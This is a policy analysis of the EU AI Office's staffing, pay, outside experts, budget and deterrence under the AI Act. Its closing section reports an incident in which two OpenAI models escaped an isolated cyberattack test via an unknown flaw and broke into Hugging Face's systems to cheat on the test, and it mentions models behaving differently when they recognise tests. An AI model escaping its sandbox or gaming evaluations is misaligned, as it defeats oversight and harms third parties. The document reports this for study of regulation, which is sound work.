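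Almost all of this work concerns AI systems, not general-purpose models. The Commission wanted the staff for the systems that the Omnibus placed under the Office's supervision, and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new AI systems under official oversight before selling them. AP says that the 38 will monitor companies "like OpenAI and DeepSeek", which could mislead readers. They may well do so, but they will mainly monitor the products that such companies sell. The Commission expects some overlap, since officials who have evaluated a company's model will already understand much of the chatbot that runs on it.

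Moving the 15 existing staff could weaken the supervision of models. The Commission planned to move five permanent officials, about five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise, three people to set up the sandbox and two to manage IT tools. In the same document, it described the Office's staff as "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act, so each person who moves leaves other work behind. The Office would need the legal experts to investigate a model provider.

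The estimate is also out of date. The Commission made it before the European Parliament and the Council added the ban on systems that generate abusive sexual images, so it cannot include the cases the ban will bring. But the final law also leaves more of the pre-sale checks to accredited testing bodies, which should save the Office some time.

It is unclear when the new staff will start. The Commission budgeted half a year's pay for them in 2026, which implies a mid-2026 start, and AP wrote that the Office was expanding "now". But according to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 more to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case the two units will grow from 71 people to about 110, but the new staff will start between 5 and 17 months after enforcement began. If they are separate posts,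 the total could reach about 150.

### Three estimates of how many people the Office needs

Three public estimates of how many staff the Office needs range from 150 to more than 200. As reported, none of them includes a list of tasks and the time each takes.

Voss argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units should have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He compared them with the UK's institute for testing advanced AI, which he said already had more than 150 staff, five times the number working on the AI Act in Brussels. Virkkunen had also promised that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act would reach 200 by then, and Voss wanted the same for AI.

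The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has grown further since he wrote. Transformer reported that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The whole AI Office had about half as many people at the time. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that he found it hard to understand why the Office was "much less ambitious" when it had a law to enforce and the British institute did not.

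But the institute's size is an imperfect guide to what an enforcement body needs. The institute tests models and studies their risks. It does not prepare fines, manage confidential case files or defend its decisions in court, and no law requires it to supervise every provider on the market. Its size also reflects how much the British government chose to spend, which may be more or less than the work requires.

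The British institute's 90 technical staff are a better basis for comparison, because both bodies need people who can test models. The AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 people in total, so it must have fewer than half as many technical staff, and the EU also needs lawyers and case handlers. The Office can make up part of the difference by paying outside experts to run tests. It also needs to do less original research, since it can use methods that the institute and others have published.

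The Digital Services Act team is a closer match because it belongs to the same institution and also investigates very large technology companies and prepares fines against them. Christoph points out that this team could draw on years of experience in competition cases and on a larger staff than the AI Office has. But the 200 staff were only promised when Voss cited them, and he did not show that supervising models takes as many people as supervising platforms. His figure reflects the priority he thinks AI should have within the Commission much more than how long the work takes.

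The second estimate comes from Pour Demain, an organisation that works on European AI policy. According to Christoph, it judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached this number. The target is lower than Voss's and gives the Commission four or five years longer to meet it.

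The third appears in Dagens PS, which says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. It credits "Théophile Touzet", an AI researcher, with the accompanying estimate that about 35 people currently do this work. The article probably means Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, whom Soares had quoted a few days earlier on how the Office should use its new powers, but neither article confirms this. The Dagens PS article gives no calculation, so the figure is at best an expert's judgement. If it comes from Chloé Touzet, it comes from someone whose organisation had just helped to write a letter urging the Commission to use its powers firmly.

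The similarity of the last two figures is weak evidence that they are right, because few people in Brussels work on this subject and they may have read each other's reports. The figures also describe different teams. In July 2026, the two enforcement units had just over a third of the staff they needed by Voss's figure of 200, and the team for the most powerful models had less than a quarter of the staff it needed by the Dagens PS figure of 150.

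### What more staff would cost, and who could pay

The UK started with more money than the AI Office, as well as more freedom in how to use it. Transformer, citing figures from the Center for Future Generations, reports that the British institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. At the article's exchange rates, the British sum was about two and a half times as large. Transformer does not say how many years each sum was meant to cover, so neither can be treated as an annual budget.

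The Omnibus proposal shows more clearly what extra staff cost. The European Commission put the total for its new tasks at about €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. The 2027 figure includes €4.86 million in pay for 48 people (43 contract staff and five experts on loan from national governments), or about €101,000 each. The other five of the 53 are apparently the permanent officials, for whom the Commission set aside €940,000 a year, or €188,000 each.

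Expanding the two enforcement units from 71 people to Voss's 200 would cost about €13 million a year in pay at the lower rate, or about €24 million if all the new staff were permanent officials. Computing power, secure test rooms and outside experts would cost extra. The higher figure matters because the Parliament and the Council asked for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, while the Commission's plan relied mostly on contracts.

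These sums are small for the EU, but the Commission still has to find the money. It planned to take most of the funding for the Omnibus tasks from Digital Europe, a programme that supports the development and use of digital technology. For 2027, it intended to request a transfer from the programme's AI budget as part of that year's budget procedure. The people who supervise AI companies would then compete for money with projects that help Europeans build and use AI.

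The companies could pay instead, as they do under the Digital Services Act. Article 43 of that law requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. The Commission estimates the cost of supervising them and divides it among them, taking account of how many users each has in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, enough for the salaries of about 49 contract staff at the rate in the Omnibus proposal.

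The AI Act does not charge providers of general-purpose models a fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Its charges for pre-sale checks and its recovery of enforcement costs apply only to AI systems, so neither funds the routine review of model providers' safety reports.

Revenue from a fee could grow with the number of providers, and the Office would no longer have to take money from AI projects. A fee would also be a steadier source of income than recovering costs from offenders, which brings in nothing when companies obey the law and gives a regulator a financial reason to find violations.

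However, the formula in the Digital Services Act would work badly for AI. A company that makes a loss has no net income, so it pays nothing, and a young AI company can train one of the world's most capable models while losing money. A cap linked to turnover would avoid this problem, although small European developers would probably need an exemption.

Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI may have to pay the existing fee anyway. But that fee pays for supervision under that Act, so it would not fund the officials who examine the model behind ChatGPT.

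### A year's work for the safety unit: an invented example

A count of the Office's tasks would make the estimates of what it needs much easier to judge. The case numbers and working times in the invented example below are all assumptions.

Suppose each staff member works 200 days a year. Providers send 36 reports on their models, and an official needs 25 days to read each one, check the evidence and discuss it with the company. A deep evaluation, in which the Office tests a model itself, takes 150 days of work. A formal investigation takes 600 days of work, or three people for a year, because it includes preparing the file and answering the company's lawyers. Companies also report 40 serious incidents, and each takes ten days to follow up.

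| Task | Days per case | Cases in a quiet year | Days | Cases in a busy year | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports | 25 | 36 | 900 | 36 | 900 |
| Deep evaluations | 150 | 8 | 1,200 | 24 | 3,600 |
| Investigations | 600 | 3 | 1,800 | 9 | 5,400 |
| Serious incidents | 10 | 40 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| **Total** | | | **4,300** | | **10,300** |
| **Full-time staff** | | | **About 22** | | **About 52** |

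A team of 40 has 8,000 working days a year. That leaves plenty of time to spare in the quiet year, but is 2,300 days short of what the busy year requires. The team could manage nine investigations and eight evaluations (7,900 days in total), or three investigations and 24 evaluations (6,700 days), but not nine investigations and 24 evaluations in the same year.

Even this is too generous, because officials also have to answer questions from the Parliament, meet the AI Board, revise guidance and train new colleagues. If such work takes up a quarter of their time, the team has 6,000 days left for cases. That is still enough for the quiet year, but the team can no longer increase either evaluations or investigations to the level of the busy year.

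The mix of skills on the team also limits how much it can do. The 24 evaluations in the busy year need 18 full-time testers. If only 12 of the 40 people could test an advanced model themselves, they would complete at most 16 evaluations, even if the team's lawyers had time to spare. The Regulation and Compliance unit could help a great deal by taking over much of the legal work on investigations, but it also coordinates with 27 member states, and the new cases about AI systems will need its lawyers too.

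The result depends heavily on the assumed working times. If evaluations and investigations take twice as long as in the table, and staff still spend a quarter of their time on other work, the quiet year needs about 49 people and the busy year about 129. The busy-year figure is not far below the estimates of 150 and 160, so those estimates are plausible if the Office pursues many companies at once and each case takes a long time, but they look too high if it reads every report carefully and opens two or three investigations a year.

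The example also leaves out the Office's work on the requests for information that the Commission sent to more than 30 companies in August 2026. If an official needed ten days to read each reply and write follow-up questions, 30 replies would take 300 days, or a year's work for one and a half people. The Office can plan for this work because it decides how many requests to send, but it has much less control over incidents. If three of the 40 incidents in the example led to investigations, they would add about 1,800 days, or a year's work for nine more people.

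## How the Office gets technical expertise

The Office would struggle to find nine more people at short notice, especially if they had to know how to test an advanced model. It hires such people, which takes months and is limited by EU rules on pay and nationality, and it also brings in outsiders for part of the work.

### From vacancy to contract

In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists posts for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and sets out the steps applicants must complete.

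An applicant fills in a form by 8 September 2026 and registers in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office. When a post becomes vacant, officials look through the applications for the best matches. They may then invite her to an interview and a multiple-choice test on a computer, which she must pass before she can start. An invitation to either does not guarantee her a job. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment if the EU's budget for 2027, or the long-term budget that follows it, leaves no money for the posts. If all goes well, she starts in 2027. Her first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years at most.

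An engineer with these skills will probably get other offers while waiting to be hired. Uuk told Transformer in September 2025 that some candidates had taken other jobs while the Office processed their applications. The people who can most easily find another job are often the ones the Office most needs, and slow hiring makes it more likely to lose them.

The six-year limit is a problem for long cases. If the engineer starts in 2027 and tests a model in 2029, the limitation period could still allow the Commission to fine the provider in 2032. By the time a court hears the appeal, her contract will have run out. She could stay longer only by getting a different kind of post, such as a permanent official's, which normally requires passing an open competition.

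The Commission also wants a wide range of skills from a small number of recruits. Its list for technology specialists has ten sub-profiles, including model evaluation, computer chips, economic forecasting and the security of model weights. The Commission does not say how many of the 40 posts are for technology specialists. If half were, there would be an average of two people for each sub-profile.

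### What the Office pays

EU pay scales are fixed, so managers have little room to improve an offer. Transformer found recent vacancies at the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told the publication that these salaries would be good in any member state and almost any other sector, but could not compete with what AI experts earn.

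*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay at the Office with that at the UK's AI Security Institute, leading AI companies and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Two of the three co-authors work at The Future Society, a non-profit that takes part in debates on EU AI policy.

| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
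| AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | Policy $49,000–74,000; legal $58,000–101,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | No figure |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, some above $724,000 | $199,000–290,000 |

The company figures are rough because they come from websites where employees report their own pay, and they exclude shares. Low EU taxes narrow the pay gap between Brussels and London in practice, but the lowest British salary for a senior technical role is still higher than the Office's highest.

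The Office pays lawyers and policy staff about as well as the British institute does, or better, so its pay falls short of other public employers' mainly for technical staff. The British government pays its technical experts far more than its policy staff, while the Commission puts both on the same scale.

Closing the pay gap with London would not cost much. Raising the pay of 20 specialists from the middle of the Office's range to the middle of the British range would cost about $1.4 million a year. The Commission could probably find that money, but it cannot simply decide to pay an engineer more than the salary scale allows.

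### Who can apply, and who came

Applicants must be citizens of an EU country, with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. These rules exclude an Indian researcher who has worked in Paris for ten years but is not an EU citizen, and an Irish engineer who speaks only English.

The pool of candidates is small. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that there are few AI experts with European nationality and that many of the most sought-after move to the United States for higher pay. Those who stay in Europe often prefer cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

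Transformer also reported pressure to balance the Office's staff among the 27 nationalities, which slowed recruitment further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. The EU's Staff Regulations support his view. They require the institutions to recruit on the broadest possible geographical basis but forbid them to reserve posts for nationals of a particular country. A manager can therefore hire two excellent testers from the same country, even if her superiors would prefer more balance.

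Even so, the Office has recruited some very good people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford University and the American research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Money cannot have been the main reason any of them joined. The Office can offer work that no company or research institute can, because its staff can demand access to a model and help decide what the provider must change.

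Senior posts were harder to fill. In September 2025, more than a month after providers' duties had begun, the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The adviser was supposed to work on evaluating general-purpose models, so for at least nine months the Office lacked the scientist best placed to advise it on which tests were worth running. The Office also lost at least two members of staff to the British institute in 2025.

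### What the British institute does differently

The British government freed its institute from much of civil service procedure. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that this let it act like "great startups within government". It can pay more than the civil service normally does and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Its senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

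The EU's rules for contract staff, the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, allow the Commission to authorise exceptions to the citizenship requirement, but it offered none in its July 2026 call. It could make them for the few technical profiles that are hardest to fill, although it would need to vet people who will handle AI companies' secrets.

The same rules allow an EU institution to take on a "special adviser", who may keep another job and negotiates pay directly with the institution. The Office could use this to hire a leading scientist for two days a week. It would be an awkward way to employ a team of 20 full-time testers, and an adviser who kept a job at an AI company would have a conflict of interest.

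A more radical idea is to take the work out of the Commission's departments. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, discuss a separate EU agency for AI and prefer a mixture of Commission staff and agencies. An agency would be more independent, but it would not solve the pay problem by itself, because EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission. The European Central Bank, by contrast, sets its own conditions of employment. The EU's legislators would probably have to change the law to give AI specialists a separate pay scale.

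Novelli and colleagues point out that national authorities, unlike the AI Office, have a legal duty to keep enough permanently available staff with expertise in AI. They thought legislators had probably expected the Office to use the staff and infrastructure of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. DG CONNECT can supply lawyers and accountants, but it has few people who can test an advanced model.

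### The scientific panel

The Commission can avoid several of these obstacles by using people it does not employ. In June 2026 it appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, among the members. Most members work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës from Belgium is vice-chair.

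Nationality matters here too, but the rules are looser. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. No more than three may come from any one of these countries, and each should have at least one if a suitable person applies. Up to 12 of the 60 seats can go to people from elsewhere, and 11 did, according to the nationalities on the Commission's list. These 11 people can advise the Office but cannot apply for a job there unless they also hold an EU passport.

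The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields, such as testing models or measuring the computing power used in training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025, closed them in September and announced the members on 1 June 2026. The process took nearly a year, though the appointments are part-time and last two years unless the Commission renews them.

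Now that the panel exists, officials can consult it much faster. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A few members could explain in an afternoon what officials might need weeks to learn by reading.

The panel's members have other jobs. If each of the 60 members gave the Office ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 working days, as much as three full-time officials. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested and appointed them to lead or contribute to. Otherwise it refunds their travel and, in some cases, their living expenses. A member who prepares an alert on her own initiative is therefore unpaid. This is a poor arrangement, because such alerts are most valuable when the Office has overlooked a danger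 and so has not asked anyone to look into it.

An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. A member who first wants the Commission to request information from the provider must lead a task for the panel and have the backing of a third of the members, or 20 people. The Office can still refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. These thresholds protect companies from alerts that only one researcher believes are justified, but they could also delay an alert by days or weeks when a model is already causing harm.

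### How independent the panel is

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests from the past five years, including any support their research institution has received from organisations with an interest in AI. The Commission publishes these declarations. A past job or a company grant to a member's university does not automatically disqualify the member.

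This compromise is sensible but uncomfortable. Miles Brundage, an American member of the panel, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and knows from experience, as few people in Brussels do, how such a company decides whether to release a model. If the Commission excluded everyone with that kind of past, the panel would be easier to defend but less able to spot a misleading safety report. The Commission could reasonably keep former employees off tasks about their old company, since the rules already require it to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work.

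Novelli and colleagues question the need for both this panel and the Advisory Forum, a separate body in which companies, academics and civil society organisations advise the Commission and the AI Board. Merging them would save some administration, but that seems too small a benefit to justify putting company representatives in the group that decides whether to issue an alert about a company's model.

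### Hired testers

The Office pays contractors for work that takes more than a few days. The notice for its largest known contract of this kind, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks for help monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the contract's total value at €9.08 million, divided into six parts.

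*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, gives the amounts:

| Subject | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control over a model | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| Wider risks to society | €1.2 million |

The remaining €1.08 million is for the sixth part, on evaluating AI agents. According to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a German listing of the contract, contractors for the five risks hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes too great. They also develop tests that only the Commission may use.

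Private tests matter because a company can train its model to do well on questions it has already seen. The same few specialists often write the questions about biological weapons for everybody. SecureBio (2026), which studies biological threats, announced that it would develop evaluations for the Commission and that it already had a similar contract with the US government. OpenAI has used SecureBio's virology questions to test its models. If the Commission bought the same questions, it would learn little that OpenAI had not already told it.

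A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors will help them. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work that includes trying to break models' safeguards and briefing the Commission on new models and incidents.

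€1.8 million is a small sum for six organisations over three years. At €600,000 a year, it would pay for two or three research engineers at METR's rates. If all six contracts last three years, the full €9.08 million would pay for about 30 contract staff at the Office for that time. The Office could not have recruited 30 such people, so it was right to buy their time instead, but it should not expect this money to cover several large evaluations a year in each field.

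The tender was not a fast way to get help either. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* gives 25 August 2025 as the deadline for bids, and FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026 that it had won. Bidders waited more than five months for an answer, about as long as many job applicants. But the Office now has specialists under contract and can give them work without a new competition.

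Because the field is so small, some of the Office's outside experts have more than one role. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, also sits on the scientific panel. Technopolis Group, the consultancy that won the contract on wider risks to society, had earlier helped the Office to prepare the Code. It will know the text well but may be slower than a newcomer to notice parts that do not work. The Office can ask someone else to review work affected by such overlaps, provided another reviewer is available.

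Contractors also need powerful computers to run their tests. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the Office would get enough computing power, and warned that commercial cloud services could be a security risk when testers have special access to a model. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop models that the Office supervises. In September 2026, the Commission was reported to be building secure test environments, which would help with this.

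### Other public bodies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT and has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It can help judge whether a provider protects its model weights properly, but it has no particular expertise in risks outside cybersecurity, such as voter manipulation.

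The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, runs the scientific panel's secretariat with the Office. The Centre's researchers are Commission staff, so the Office can work with them without issuing a tender or showing confidential files to a private company.

National governments can also lend staff. A seconded national expert normally stays on her employer's payroll while the Commission pays her an allowance, so she costs the Office little. But the member states need these people themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that national authorities are building their own AI teams and competing with the Office for the same specialists. A German draft law from September 2025, for example, would have given that country's authority 100 posts.

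The Office belongs to an international network of government AI institutes. The network began in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to compare their methods. Using a test that British or Japanese scientists have already tried can save the Office months of work. But the Office cannot give orders to a foreign institute or freely share what a provider has told it in confidence. The British institute also depends on good relations with providers for much of its access to new models, so it might not want its results used as evidence for a fine.

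### Evaluators chosen by the companies

The Code also brings in outside expertise. Companies that have signed its safety chapter must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early enough and could not find anyone suitable.

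Having companies arrange their own outside evaluations puts the cost on them and can produce far more testing than the Office could pay for. It also gives the company a good deal of influence, because it chooses the evaluator, usually pays it, and decides how much time it gets with the model before release. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to word a bad result gently. The exception for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator will also be hard to check in a field with so few specialists. An official would need to know who was available at the time and whether the company offered them reasonable terms.

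The Office can use these reports to decide where to look more closely, but it should be more careful about relying on them to close a case.

### What outsiders cannot do for the Office

The Office can draw on 60 advisers and several teams of contractors, as well as evaluators paid by the companies, so there is some case for employing only a few coordinators of its own. It would be wasteful to employ a full-time expert on nerve agents for three weeks of work a year. Even METR, which concentrates almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, has about 30 staff, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The Office would need several times that many to cover every serious risk in the same depth by itself.

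The Dutch firm's complaint about its customer-service assistant shows the limits of relying on contractors. Suppose the Office hires a contractor to test the American provider's model, and the model sends data to an unknown address in three of 500 trials. The contractor can report this number accurately, but the Office must still decide whether it is a breach of the provider's duties or an acceptable rate of error. If the provider's engineers reply that the contractor used unrealistic instructions, the Office must also judge who is right, because the contractor cannot rule on a dispute about its own work.

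That person must also be involved when the contract is written, because a contractor tests what the contract describes. If the official who writes it does not know that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, she will not ask for trials that look like ordinary use. The contractor might point out the omission, or might run only the tests specified.

If the evaluator has to explain the tests in court, the provider's lawyers will ask about every other client it has had. The Commission's check of an evaluator's contracts helps, but it may go back only 12 months, so an evaluator that worked for the same provider 13 months earlier could still pass. A longer period would prevent more conflicts of interest, but it would also leave fewer people who can do the work.

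For these reasons, outside experts can make a good internal team much more productive, but they cannot replace it. The Office should contract for rare specialities and for extra staff on large tests, and use its scarce permanent posts for people who can design an evaluation and argue about the results with a provider's engineers. At British rates, ten such people would cost at most $1.75 million a year in base pay. Hiring them would be a better investment than signing more contracts that nobody in the Office knows enough to supervise.

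## Whether more resources would lead to better enforcement

Ten good testers would improve enforcement only if a shortage of skilled staff is what holds the Office back. People who want a larger Office usually assume that it is. Their argument has three premises:

- Fines deter companies only if the Office is likely to find and prove breaches.
- Finding and proving breaches takes skilled staff.
- The Office has too few skilled staff.

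A British case shows that even a routine breach can create extra work for a regulator. Between July 2024 and August 2025, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sent Meta two formal notices and three requests for clarification for a review of the market in business text messages. Meta answered five questions inaccurately. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Ofcom had to spend extra resources finding the errors and checking the data. Ofcom fined Meta £450,000, after a 25% discount for admitting liability and settling. The AI Office would find it much harder to detect a false answer about how an AI model behaved in testing.

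Whether the Office has too few people is less certain, since that depends on how many cases it pursues. Those who argue that more resources would improve enforcement must also assume, though they seldom say so, that the Commission will be willing and legally able to punish a breach once officials have proved it.

### How the chance of a fine affects a company's choice

In the standard formula for deterrence, the expected penalty is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is higher than the cost of complying.

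A hypothetical provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, is €600 million. Complying with the rules would cost it €40 million. If the chance of the maximum fine is 5%, the expected penalty is €30 million, and the company saves money by breaking the law. At 10%, the expected penalty is €60 million, and compliance is cheaper. The expected penalty equals the cost of compliance when the chance of a fine is just under 7%.

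That 5% chance would result if the Office noticed 40% of breaches and could prove half of those, and the Commission then fined the provider in a quarter of the cases it could win (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05). With better testers, the Office might notice 60% of breaches and prove 70% of those, which would raise the chance of a fine to 10.5%. But the Commission could raise the chance from 5% to 10% without hiring anyone, by fining providers in half of the cases it could win. If it never fined anyone, new testers would not increase the expected penalty.

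The example also assumes the maximum fine. If the provider expects to pay €120 million instead, compliance is cheaper only if the chance of a fine is above one in three. Delay also weakens the threat. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year will treat a €600 million fine five years away as about €373 million today. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is then €37 million, which is again below the cost of compliance. Slow procedures could therefore cancel out the benefit of doubling the chance of a fine.

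The formula leaves out reputation and the risk of losing access to the EU market. A provider whose model is found to leak customer data could lose business worldwide, whatever the fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says they did under earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

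Suppose the invented provider earns €5 billion a year in the EU. A three-month ban would cost it €1.25 billion in revenue, so a 2% chance of a ban adds €25 million to the expected penalty. Even if only half of the lost revenue is lost profit, the ban adds €12.5 million. With a 5% chance of a fine, that raises the expected penalty from €30 million to €42.5 million, just above the cost of compliance.

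Market access matters even more for small companies with very capable models. A young company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million. If proper safety testing costs it €5 million, skipping the tests is cheaper on average even with a 30% chance of the maximum fine, because the expected fine is €4.5 million.

### Political will

The Commission may lack the will to punish large companies, especially American ones. Most of the leading model providers are American, so a large fine would probably strain relations with the US government. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and, as Soares reports, warned that it would pay "a very big price". Dagens PS quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish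 member of the European Parliament, who fears that the US government will see enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

Executives from 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Mistral still signed the Code. In September 2026, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not yet decided whether to tighten AI regulation, because of the possible costs if other countries did not follow.

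Researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, pressed for firm enforcement before it began. They sent von der Leyen an open letter on 9 July 2026, according to *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that was one of the seven groups behind the letter. Its backers included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. The letter also went to Henna Virkkunen and called for full use of the enforcement powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed it. Soares reports that the signatories also argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where companies deserved them.

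Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". If she is right, that period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027. The Office's next group of recruits starts in 2027, so most of them will arrive too late to affect that period.

The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also support strong enforcement on AI, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Some businesses want firm enforcement too, at least against dominant platforms. In *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a letter to von der Leyen of 22 July, European entrepreneurs, investors and organisations complained that the promise to enforce that law was "still largely unkept".

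Lack of will cannot be the whole explanation. The Commission did announce the Google fine, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that large technology companies had been fined billions of euros in the past week. Legislators also kept to the timetable for model providers when they postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that they justified the postponement partly by late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. If they had mainly wanted to spare American AI companies, they could have used the same law to delay the Commission's power to fine those companies.

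The will to enforce the rules is also hard to separate from resources. The Commission decides how many posts to request, so a staff shortage may be a sign that enforcement is a low priority. A shortage can also weaken the will to act. A commissioner who expects a dispute with Washington will want a case that the Commission is sure to win, and a small team will struggle to build one.

By November, a second open letter, from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, had gone to the leaders of the EU's member states (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The three groups want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

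### The Hugging Face breach and the limits of the law

More staff will not help if the AI Act does not cover the conduct in question. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of this so far.

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Two of the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Stan writes that they did this to cheat on the test.

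The New York Times report describes enforcement over the breach as murky because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Article 2(8) does exclude research, testing and development of AI models before a company puts them on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that exception probably gives enforcers little help here, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory and OpenAI had not planned to test its models on Hugging Face.

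OpenAI would still have trouble relying on the exemption for both models. Stan calls one of them, Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the test took place after its release. The company would then need a different argument, such as that the version it tested was a new model.

The duties to notify the Commission of a new advanced model and, under Article 55, to deal with systemic risks also apply during development. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with systems that get out of control.

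The Act is probably best read as making a provider answerable for risks from development once it sells the model. If the provider releases a model after running careless tests, the Commission can ask why its risk assessment missed the danger. If it never releases the model in the EU, the case for holding it responsible is much weaker. A company could keep its most capable system for its own research, and the Office might have little power over the company even if the system attacked a European hospital. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is not stated in Article 92. Models that a company keeps for internal research also fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model.

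Timing is also a problem, because the attack happened before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. A penalty for the July events alone would therefore be open to challenge in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that OpenAI's safeguards were still inadequate after 2 August.

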